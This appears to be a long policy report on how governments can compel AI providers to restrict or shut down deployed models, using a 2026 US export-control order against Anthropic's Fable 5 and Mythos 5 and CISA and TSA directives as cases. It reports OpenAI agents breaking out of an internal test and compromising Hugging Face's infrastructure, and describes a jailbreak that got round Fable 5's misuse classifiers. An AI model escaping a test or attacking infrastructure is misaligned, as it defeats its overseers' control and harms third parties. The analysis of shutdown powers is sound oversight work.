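# Compelling AI providers to restrict or shut down deployed models in a crisis

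## What a deployed AI model is and who can stop it

A deployed AI model is one that people are already using. Its provider is the company that serves it to users or customers, and usually the company that developed it. A government might use the law to make the provider restrict or shut down the model if criminals are found to be using it to break into computer networks, or if a safeguard turns out to fail in a way nobody noticed before release. It might also do so after a loss of control, when human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system.

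Companies test their models before release, but dangers can still emerge afterwards. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for responding to incidents with advanced models, gives two main reasons. Testers miss some risks because a model in public use is exposed to people, software and attacks that laboratory tests do not reproduce. A model can also become more capable after release, when its developer updates it or users find better ways to connect it to other software.

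### Weights, inference and access

An AI model consists mainly of a file of learned numbers, called weights. The developer trains the model by adjusting its weights over a vast number of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Running the finished model to produce outputs is called inference, and it happens every time somebody asks a chatbot a question.

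Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, estimates that a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on a single cluster of a few chips. Anyone with a copy of the weights can therefore run the model without its developer's help. A large provider runs many copies at once to meet demand, so stopping the model means stopping all of them.

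A model also differs from the product around it. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. An order to suspend ChatGPT would leave GPT-5 running in other companies' products, while ChatGPT might keep running on another model if the order covered only GPT-5.

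People use a model mainly through the provider's own app or website, or through other software that calls the model through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one company's program sends requests to another's. A business or public body that builds a provider's model into its own product or operations is called a deployer. Its customers may not know which provider's model they are using.

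### One request, from the customer's software to the chips

Suppose a travel company runs a chat assistant on Claude, Anthropic's family of models. It buys access through a service that connects Anthropic's API to customer accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic's documentation for the service, *Claude Platform on AWS*, describes how a request is handled. When a traveller types a question, the company's software sends it to AWS with the name of a model, a limit on the reply's length, and credentials that identify the account. AWS checks the credentials, and a gateway forwards the request to Anthropic with a signed token. Anthropic then runs the model on infrastructure that it manages, which may be outside AWS, though the customer can restrict the request to a particular geography. The chips compute a reply, which is sent back to the traveller.

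Five parties could interrupt that exchange. The travel company, as deployer, could withdraw its assistant or name a different model in its requests, though this would affect only its own customers.

Anthropic, as provider, has the finest control, because it can refuse one account, one kind of request or one model and leave everything else running. Providers already do this routinely. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the documentation of AWS, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and found that all four control who may use which model, filter outputs, limit the rate of requests and retire old model versions on a schedule. Anthropic's published limits range from 50 requests a minute for customers in its first tier to 4,000 in its fourth. Its usage policy allows it to slow, then suspend, then end a customer's access. But companies built these controls largely for billing, capacity and abuse,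 and their existence does not show how quickly a provider could apply them to every customer at once.

AWS, as cloud host, could reject the travel company's credentials. A host that supplies the chips has stronger options. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a companion paper by Ansari, lists suspending accounts, restricting the supply of chips and refusing to run a model. The main weakness of these measures, according to the paper, is that a customer can move to a host in a less regulated jurisdiction, and the host has no control over machines on the customer's own premises.

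A network operator could block traffic to the AWS address, and an electricity supplier could cut off the data centre, but neither could single out one model. The model's name is inside an encrypted message, and the same address serves every Claude model on the platform, so a network operator would have to block them all. An electricity supplier can cut off only the whole site, including every other customer's work there, and large data centres have backup batteries and generators. O'Brien and colleagues include disconnecting power among their options, but they mean power to the part of a data centre that hosts the model, which is a job for whoever runs the building.

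An AI agent is an AI system with direct access to tools such as a web browser or a command line, so it can take actions as well as answer questions. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of powers to halt dangerous technology, Perez (2026) argues that control of an agent is divided among so many parties that stopping its activity in one place may leave it running elsewhere. For instance, a program that an agent has started on someone else's server keeps running after the provider ends inference.

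Perez recounts a case from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test and about 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion at its own end, but it did not know where the attack came from and had no access to the model. OpenAI, which was running the agents and could have ended inference, did not know it had a reason to until it traced the attack to them four days later.

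### Three deployment situations

How much an order can achieve depends above all on who holds the weights.

Some models run only on machines that their provider owns or rents. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as technically relatively straightforward as long as AI systems stay within data centres. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national dependence on foreign AI, concludes from the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models that a government can, at any time and without notice, withdraw a frontier model that customers reach through a commercial interface. An order to the provider alone could end all use of such a model if nobody has stolen or leaked its weights.

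Other models also run on clouds or private installations that the provider does not operate. AWS, for example, sells Claude in two forms. Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS and sets its rate limits. AWS operates the whole inference stack for Amazon Bedrock, its own service for running models from several developers, and sets the limits there itself. It keeps each developer's models on Bedrock in dedicated accounts that the developers cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Customers can run work on both services and switch between them if one fails, so an order confined to Anthropic's own servers could push traffic onto Bedrock and stop very little of it.

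Providers have even less control over models in private installations. According to Axios' report *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that once the Pentagon has deployed its technology, the company has no visibility into it, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch". Anthropic had an interest in saying so, since the filing aimed to rebut the government's claim that the company was a risk to the military supply chain, as Newsday reported. Still, the claim is consistent with AWS' description of Bedrock, where the developer also has no access to the accounts that hold its model. An order could end all use of a model in this second situation only if it also bound the cloud hosts and the owners of private installations, or if the provider's contracts let the provider make them stop.

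The third situation involves open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls such a release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release. O'Brien and colleagues exclude these models from their framework because the restrictions they discuss would be largely unenforceable. An order could make the developer take down its own service and download page, and could bind any host the authorities can identify, but it could not recall copies that others already have.

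### Restriction, rollback and shutdown

The term "deployment correction" covers three kinds of action a provider can take on a model after release. A restriction is any limit short of shutdown on who may use the model, how often, with which capabilities or for what purpose. A rollback replaces the model with an earlier version while the service continues. A shutdown ends all inference by the model on the systems the order covers. It need not destroy the weights, so the provider can restore the service later.

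The distinctions between these measures are less firm in practice. The June 2026 order was a restriction by its terms, since it barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. A rollback helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault. When nobody can be sure that it does, O'Brien and colleagues allow for withdrawing several past versions together. They also expect shutdown to do the most damage to people who rely on the model, because it can break the products that deployers have built on it, and in some industries the interruption could cause deaths.

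### Orders, requests, pauses and approvals

An order here means a legally binding instruction from a public authority to a named operator. Three other things can have much the same effect and are easily confused with one.

A company can legally refuse a government request. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request and under protest. Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary agreements that date back to 2024. If OpenAI had refused, the government would have needed some other legal power to force the delay, although from outside the delay looked much like obedience to an order.

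A voluntary pause is the company's own decision. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it invented facts. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that these cases predict much about the future, because neither model had been available long enough for other businesses to depend on it. A provider whose model runs inside thousands of products has far more to lose by withdrawing it. Much of the public argument in 2026 was about a different kind of pause, one on the development of new models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed coordinated checkpoints on development in September, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. Perez observes that such a scheme would slow the arrival of future systems but leave open how anyone would stop one already in operation.

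Pre-release approval is binding, like an order, but it comes before the public has the model. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, on advanced models, expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Perez adds that the order also leaves open who may halt a model after release. A state could have one of these powers without the other. Approval avoids the disruption of taking a service away from users, but it does nothing about a danger that appears six months after launch.

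### Four questions for any such power

Perez objects to the phrase "kill switch" because it suggests an engineering problem. To test this, Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. Roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis involved no stop. For harms such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring, somebody usually had the practical means to intervene but no clear legal authority. For vehicles, robots and agents, the technical means were mostly missing.

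The figures need some care because a database of harms tends to miss cases that somebody stopped in time, and because deciding whether a stop was possible means judging something that did not happen. Perez's survey of forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam is more reliable, since it examines written texts. Only seven of the instruments contain binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully specifies how to coordinate the stop or when the system may start again.

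A government that wants to order the correction of a deployed model faces four unanswered questions. One is the trigger, the event or finding that the law requires before an authority may issue an order. A law that requires actual harm will produce fewer mistaken orders but more late ones than a law that allows orders based on a worrying test result.

The law also has to bind the right parties. An order to the provider is enough for a model that runs only on the provider's machines. For other models, the law has to reach cloud hosts, deployers or private installations, some of them in other countries.

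The law must also settle what the recipient has to do and how fast. Stopping too quickly can be dangerous, and Perez gives the example of chemical plants, where an abrupt halt can cause the release that operators meant to prevent, so the law requires trained staff to shut down in sequence. A hospital or emergency service that depends on a model may likewise need time to move to a substitute, but a model that is helping someone attack a power grid may have to be stopped immediately.

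The last question is who verifies that the provider has carried out the order and who reviews the order itself. Verification requires evidence beyond the provider's word. In a review, a court or some other independent body can decide whether the order was justified and on what conditions the service may resume. Perez finds that existing provisions for stopping AI systems almost entirely neglect the conditions for resuming.

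## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers that evening and restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The order was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use, as Nolan reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

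### The launch and the alarm

Anthropic had released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Since April, Anthropic had limited an earlier model of this class to a small group of companies because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The companies used it to repair their own systems in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic released Mythos 5, one of the two new models, to the same group.

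Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect signs of misuse. When a classifier flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

The safety of the public release therefore depended on how hard it was to find a jailbreak, a method of getting round the classifiers. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range. Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. The US government also examined Fable 5 before release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government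 had approved the launch, while another told Axios only that the government had not objected.

On Thursday 11 June, two days after the launch, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House that users could bypass the model's safeguards, according to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Jassy mentioned the finding during a call about something else, and that officials then sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions gave Politico a slightly different account, in which the administration had asked Amazon for feedback.

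Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, has declined to discuss the conversations. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies, which it does not name, also called senior officials to complain on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

### Friday 12 June

By Friday morning, senior White House officials were meeting about the model. One official told Politico that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that the White House felt it had "proof". Dario Amodei then spoke over three calls to about half a dozen officials, including Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow and asked for more time and information, but did not commit to withdrawing the model.

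The White House and Anthropic disagree about whether officials asked the company to cooperate or ordered it to. A senior White House official said they had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and used export controls as a last resort. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government first called at 1pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and would not say what the threat was. If that is right, the deadline passed at 2:30pm, almost three hours before Anthropic received anything legally binding.

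Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern time. It required the company to get a government licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10pm.

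### From chip shipments to chatbot access

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian technology that could also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, under which a company may need a licence to send certain items to certain countries or customers.

The bureau usually extends the rules by publishing new ones, which takes time and often involves public comment. It can act faster by privately sending one company an "is-informed" letter, which requires the company to get a licence for a specified kind of transaction, effective immediately. The company can apply for the licence, so the letter is not formally a ban, but going ahead without one is illegal.

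Commerce had often used these letters to restrict chip sales. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes letters that required American makers of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to get licences for sales to specific Chinese customers that might be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction. Public restrictions on the same customers often followed. A chip company that receives such a letter knows which customer it covers and can hold back the shipment.

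Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. The first was a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). The second was a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

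Both grounds require an export, and it is far from clear that using a chatbot involves one, since the weights stay on the provider's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau took the view that using software remotely through the cloud is not an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because existing law had not traditionally covered it. The Biden administration briefly put model weights on the control list, but that rule did not cover access to a running model, and the Trump administration abandoned it in 2025.

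The order's application to foreigners inside the United States rests on the deemed export doctrine. If an American company gives controlled source code to a Canadian engineer in Texas, the law treats that as an export to Canada. The doctrine applies only if the company actually releases the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that no such release happened with Fable 5, because its users never see its weights, architecture or source code. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as a release.

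The breadth of the order was also new. The regulation on military intelligence concerns a defined set of countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign national, including British and Japanese users. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for fearing that foreign intelligence services might use them, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds.

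Commerce could argue that access may let foreign developers extract part of the technology, because they can train their own models on the answers of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. Rozenshtein also suggests that some individual answers, such as those that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. He calls the legal framework plausible on its face but doubts that it covers all remote use. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and Commerce withdrew it a week later.

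### Why everybody lost access

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off Americans as well because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An IP address may show that a user is in Ohio, but not whether the user is a US citizen. A provider would have to build a way to separate users by nationality before an order arrived.

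Business customers made the problem harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that foreign employees can reach a model indirectly, through an internal tool or an automated agent that calls it. Anthropic would see that a request came from an American company, but not who had typed it. This was also true of Mythos 5, even though only a few approved organisations had it, because those organisations employ foreigners. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

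Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed online, so customers had a substitute from the same provider, though any software that called Fable 5 by name had to be switched to another model. British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5, according to the MP Al Carns. But the model had been public for only four days, so the case, like those of Tay and Galactica, is a poor guide to the damage from withdrawing a model that many products depend on.

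### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Administration officials told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that the jailbreak opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. They also said that Anthropic brushed off the warning and could have avoided the order by taking it seriously. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details to work from.

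Anthropic gave a much milder account of the jailbreak in its statement of 12 June. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that the government would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if it applied the same standard to every company.

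Anthropic published more detail on 30 June, after reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. It disclosed that Fable 5 had also, in one case, written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Its first statement had not mentioned this. Anthropic tried the same task on eight other models, and all of them, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

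Some outside experts agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions network defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

Anthropic has the stronger case on this jailbreak because it described what the model had done and compared it with other models, while the government published no findings. However, Anthropic made the comparison itself, and it had given Moussouris the report. The government also had reasons for concern beyond these vulnerabilities. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so a broader jailbreak would have given the public abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release, and the company had said that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak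 eventually.

Officials were worried about Anthropic's control of its models before the company released Fable 5. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

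*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) also cites a person familiar with the matter who said that suspected access by a China-linked group was part of the reason for the June order. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this in their conversations.

### A decision without interagency review

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, testified about the order to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He confirmed it had not gone through an interagency review and said none was required. He distinguished licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments also review, from is-informed letters, which do not need their formal approval (S&P Global, 2026). He would not say whether Jassy had called the White House, but insisted that the order "wasn't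 based on a phone call" and that the government had assessed the risks itself.

Kessler's distinction does not fully answer a question that four House members, two from each party, had put to Lutnick on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed the steps the 2018 Act requires before it can treat something as an emerging technology. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, as published on LegalFix, several departments identify such technologies together, through a process that must include a period for public comment. The power to impose interim controls applies to technology identified in this way. So even if a letter needs no sign-off from other departments, it may still depend on an earlier decision that those departments had to help make.

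### Suspicion of selective treatment

Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the administration. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use the company's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. When they failed to agree, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in early March the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". The designation, which Anthropic is challenging in court, bars the military from using its models and defence contractors from using them on Pentagon work. Herrera and Nolan report that no American business had received the designation before.

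*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged the suspicion by citing the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The Commerce Department also did not restrict competing models that, according to Anthropic, could find the same vulnerabilities.

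Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level and that any future model that did would have to go through the government. The later request that OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6 fits that explanation, although it came before the model's launch, while Anthropic received an order after launching. Anthropic had also advertised how dangerous its model was, and Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, remarked that some government will eventually believe a company that describes its product as a munition.

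These facts do not establish a motive. Just Security points out that Commerce could have settled much of the speculation by publishing the threat it had in mind, what Anthropic had to do about it, and whether other models had the same weakness.

### The way back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington over the weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), a second letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of trusted organisations. It also exempted the foreign employees of Anthropic and those organisations, which removed the need to check each person's nationality. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, and the restrictions on Fable 5 remained.

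He withdrew all the controls on 30 June. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on its own services the next day and planned to restore it on the AWS, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as it could. By then it had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming work.

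Anthropic shut the models down within five hours of receiving the letter and took more than eighteen days to bring them back. The shutdown was fast in large part because Anthropic was an American company that chose to obey, controlled access to the models, and could offer customers Opus 4.8 in the meantime. A foreign provider might have refused, and no provider controls access to weights that anyone can download.

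The order was a poor fit for the jailbreak that prompted it. If Anthropic had been able to follow the order literally, any US citizen could have kept using the technique, while a British hospital would have lost the model. The new classifier addressed the technique directly and let everybody keep the model, but it took time to build. A temporary shutdown followed by a narrower restriction might have been reasonable if Lutnick had planned it, but his letter contained no end date.

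The letter also did not tell Anthropic what it had to fix. Lutnick mentioned the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, while officials spoke to the company about a jailbreak. One official gave Axios a third reason, that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). A better classifier would address the jailbreak but do little about the government's defences. The four House members asked Lutnick what criteria would be used to restore access and who would decide.

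The settlement covered much more than the jailbreak. According to 9to5Mac, Lutnick wrote in the letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for future releases. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to new models, as well as computing power for their own testing. Kessler told the House committee in July that other companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the administration's voluntary process.

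## How cyber directives and critical-infrastructure rules bind private operators

The Commerce Department had to stretch an export law to get Fable 5 taken offline. Other laws are designed specifically to let governments direct the operators of computer networks, pipelines and power grids in an emergency. In the United States, one agency can order other parts of the government to disconnect a product, and another can give orders directly to pipeline companies. Australia's government can send in its own specialists if a company fails to act. Laws in the EU, the UK and Canada let authorities instruct companies in listed sectors. Legislators wrote none of these laws for AI models, so whether they apply to an AI provider depends on definitions meant for other businesses.

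### CISA's directives to federal agencies

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protects the networks of the US government's civilian agencies. To deal with a known or reasonably suspected security risk, it can issue a binding operational directive, which the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions* calls "a compulsory direction to an agency". The law has also provided for emergency directives since December 2015, according to the amendment history of the U.S. Code's *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary*. These have a higher threshold, since the threat to an agency's information security must be substantial, but reasonable suspicion is still enough, so CISA can act before an attack succeeds.

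The best-known emergency directive followed the discovery that Russia's foreign intelligence service had hidden malicious code in Orion, a network-management product made by SolarWinds. On Sunday 13 December 2020, CISA's *ED 21-01* required agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions immediately, because CISA knew of no other remedy. The chief information officer of each affected department had to attest by noon on Monday that the department had done so.

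Even after SolarWinds had a patch, agencies had to wait for CISA's instructions before reconnecting Orion. CISA's guidance of 6 January 2021 set conditions that depended on how far the attackers had got. If an agency's machines had only sent an initial signal to the attackers, the agency could restore Orion after a forensic investigation and a report to CISA. If there were signs of further intrusion, the machines had to stay disconnected until the agency had consulted CISA. The National Security Agency had examined the new version and verified that the malicious code was gone, but CISA still warned that the attackers were probably well placed to find other flaws in Orion, because they had long had secret access to SolarWinds' process for building it.

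In January 2024, attackers were exploiting flaws in two Ivanti products that let staff connect to office networks remotely. On 19 January, CISA (2024) ordered agencies to apply temporary protections and to install Ivanti's updates within 48 hours of their release. After some attackers found ways round the protections, CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1* ordered agencies on Wednesday 31 January to disconnect every copy of the products by 11:59pm on Friday and to report on their progress by the following Monday.

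To bring a product back, the same document required an agency to reset the device to its factory state, rebuild it with a supported version of the software, and replace the passwords, keys and certificates that attackers might have stolen. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic contained nothing comparable. CISA had an easier task, though, because it knew which flaws the attackers were using and could describe a repair, while nobody can yet guarantee that a rebuilt model has no jailbreaks.

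CISA issued emergency directive *ED 25-03* on 25 September 2025, after attackers had found ways to stay inside certain Cisco security devices even through a restart or upgrade. Agencies had until the end of the next day to send CISA a copy of the memory of each public-facing hardware device of the affected type, so that CISA could look for signs of intrusion itself instead of relying on an official's word. They had to disconnect compromised devices at once and retire by 30 September any device that Cisco was about to stop supporting. An agency with a critical need for a device due for retirement could keep it running temporarily if it installed the latest updates, explained the need to CISA and planned for the device's removal.

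None of these directives ordered SolarWinds, Ivanti or Cisco to do anything, and their other customers were free to keep using the products. "Our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch," said Butera, a CISA official quoted on a later directive by AFCEA, an association for defence technology professionals. CISA can only encourage everyone else to follow. For example, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that on 27 October 2026 CISA gave agencies two days to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The deadline applied only to the agencies, although the repair effort was worldwide.

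### How the directives reach suppliers

Federal agencies keep much of their data on other companies' computers, and the emergency power covers systems that others run on an agency's behalf. During the SolarWinds emergency, each agency was responsible for listing its outside systems and contacting the companies that ran them. If a commercial host found an affected version, the agency had to report it to CISA.

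The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which certifies cloud services for government use, now handles much of this work centrally. In its *Supplemental Direction v2* (February 2024), FedRAMP told cloud companies holding federal information that the Ivanti directive covered them.

Two years later, CISA issued a directive on another Cisco product, SD-WAN, which connects offices across a wide area. Agencies had until 11:59pm on 26 February 2026 to report which systems they had and until 5pm on 27 February to update them, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Calls on Agencies to Secure Cisco SD-WAN Systems* (2026). On the evening of 25 February, FedRAMP emailed every cloud company in its marketplace. The email, reproduced in FedRAMP's *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems* (2026), gave the companies just under two days to find the affected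 systems, install the updates and report back. Even companies with no affected systems had to reply. In April, FedRAMP used the same procedure to pass on an updated version of the 2025 Cisco directive, giving cloud companies six days to report (FedRAMP, 2026).

The penalty for a supplier is the loss of government business. In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires federal agencies to repair the most dangerous security flaws quickly and lets them defer the rest. The directive does not apply to contractors, but it directs agencies to review their contracts with them, as the law firm Wiley explains in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). FedRAMP (2026) made matching rules a condition of certification for cloud companies. Companies must follow these rules from 7 December 2026, and FedRAMP will revoke the certification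 of any that do not comply after 7 March 2027.

Agencies themselves face little formal punishment. An earlier directive on software patches required them to report progress but did not penalise missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

A supplier may also struggle to challenge a directive in court. In September 2017, the Department of Homeland Security ordered agencies to identify products from the Russian security company Kaspersky and, ninety days later, to start removing them. Congress soon passed its own ban, which effectively superseded the directive, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. et al v. Department of Homeland Security et al* (2018). Kaspersky argued that it should have been able to respond before the department acted. The district court dismissed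 the case against the directive because the company lacked standing, the legal right to bring it, Federal News Network reported. Kaspersky's appeal also failed, according to SecurityWeek. Cancelling the directive would have helped Kaspersky little while Congress's ban remained, so the case leaves open how a court would treat a supplier harmed by a directive alone.

Some AI providers are now government suppliers of this kind. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that FedRAMP had authorised ChatGPT Enterprise and its API for federal use. If either had a dangerous flaw, CISA could order civilian agencies to stop using it, and FedRAMP could press OpenAI to repair the federal service within days. But OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* describes the federal products as separate versions with fewer features than the commercial ones. OpenAI could satisfy the government by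 fixing only those versions and leave the model running for everyone else. If criminals were using a model to attack federal networks from outside, CISA could tell agencies to block the traffic, but it could not order the provider to stop running the model.

### Pipeline directives after Colonial

On 7 May 2021, a ransomware attack hit the business network of Colonial Pipeline, which carried almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution and began restarting it five days later, after drivers had emptied many filling stations. Before the attack, the federal government had relied on voluntary guidelines for pipeline cybersecurity.

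The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, is also responsible for pipeline security. Under section 114 of title 49 of the US Code, its head can issue a security directive without notice or public comment after deciding that transportation security requires immediate action. The directive binds private companies but lapses after 90 days unless a board of senior officials from several departments ratifies it.

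TSA used this power within three weeks of the attack. Its first directive required companies to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator whom officials could reach at any time, and report gaps in their defences within 30 days. The directive applied to operators if TSA had notified them that their pipelines or liquefied gas facilities were critical.

A second directive, in July 2021, went much further, prescribing specific security measures and deadlines. TSA kept the text confidential. Pipeline companies objected that they had been given little chance to comment and that many of the measures suited office computers better than the equipment that runs a pipeline. An operator may have to test a software update for weeks before installing it on a control system that moves fuel under pressure, and may also have to wait for a planned stoppage. Companies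 could ask TSA to approve alternatives, but they had to negotiate each exception separately.

In July 2022, TSA rewrote the directive to require results and let companies propose how to achieve them. Companies had to separate their business and control networks so that one could keep working if attackers disabled the other, control who had access, watch for intrusions and fix known flaws according to risk. Each company submitted a plan describing its methods and had to follow it once TSA approved it. TSA had also lengthened the reporting deadline from 12 to 24 hours. It has renewed the directives annually, and in November 2024 it proposed permanent regulations to replace them.

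The revision gave operators more freedom but made TSA's job harder, because inspectors now had to judge whether many different plans achieved the same result. The criticism concerned lasting security measures, which can take months to install. It applies less to an instruction to disconnect one compromised device immediately, where the delay from consultation could do more harm than a clumsy order.

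A company that disobeys a directive faces statutory civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation. That fine is small for a large pipeline company, although TSA can count each day of disobedience as a further violation. The company has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the directive.

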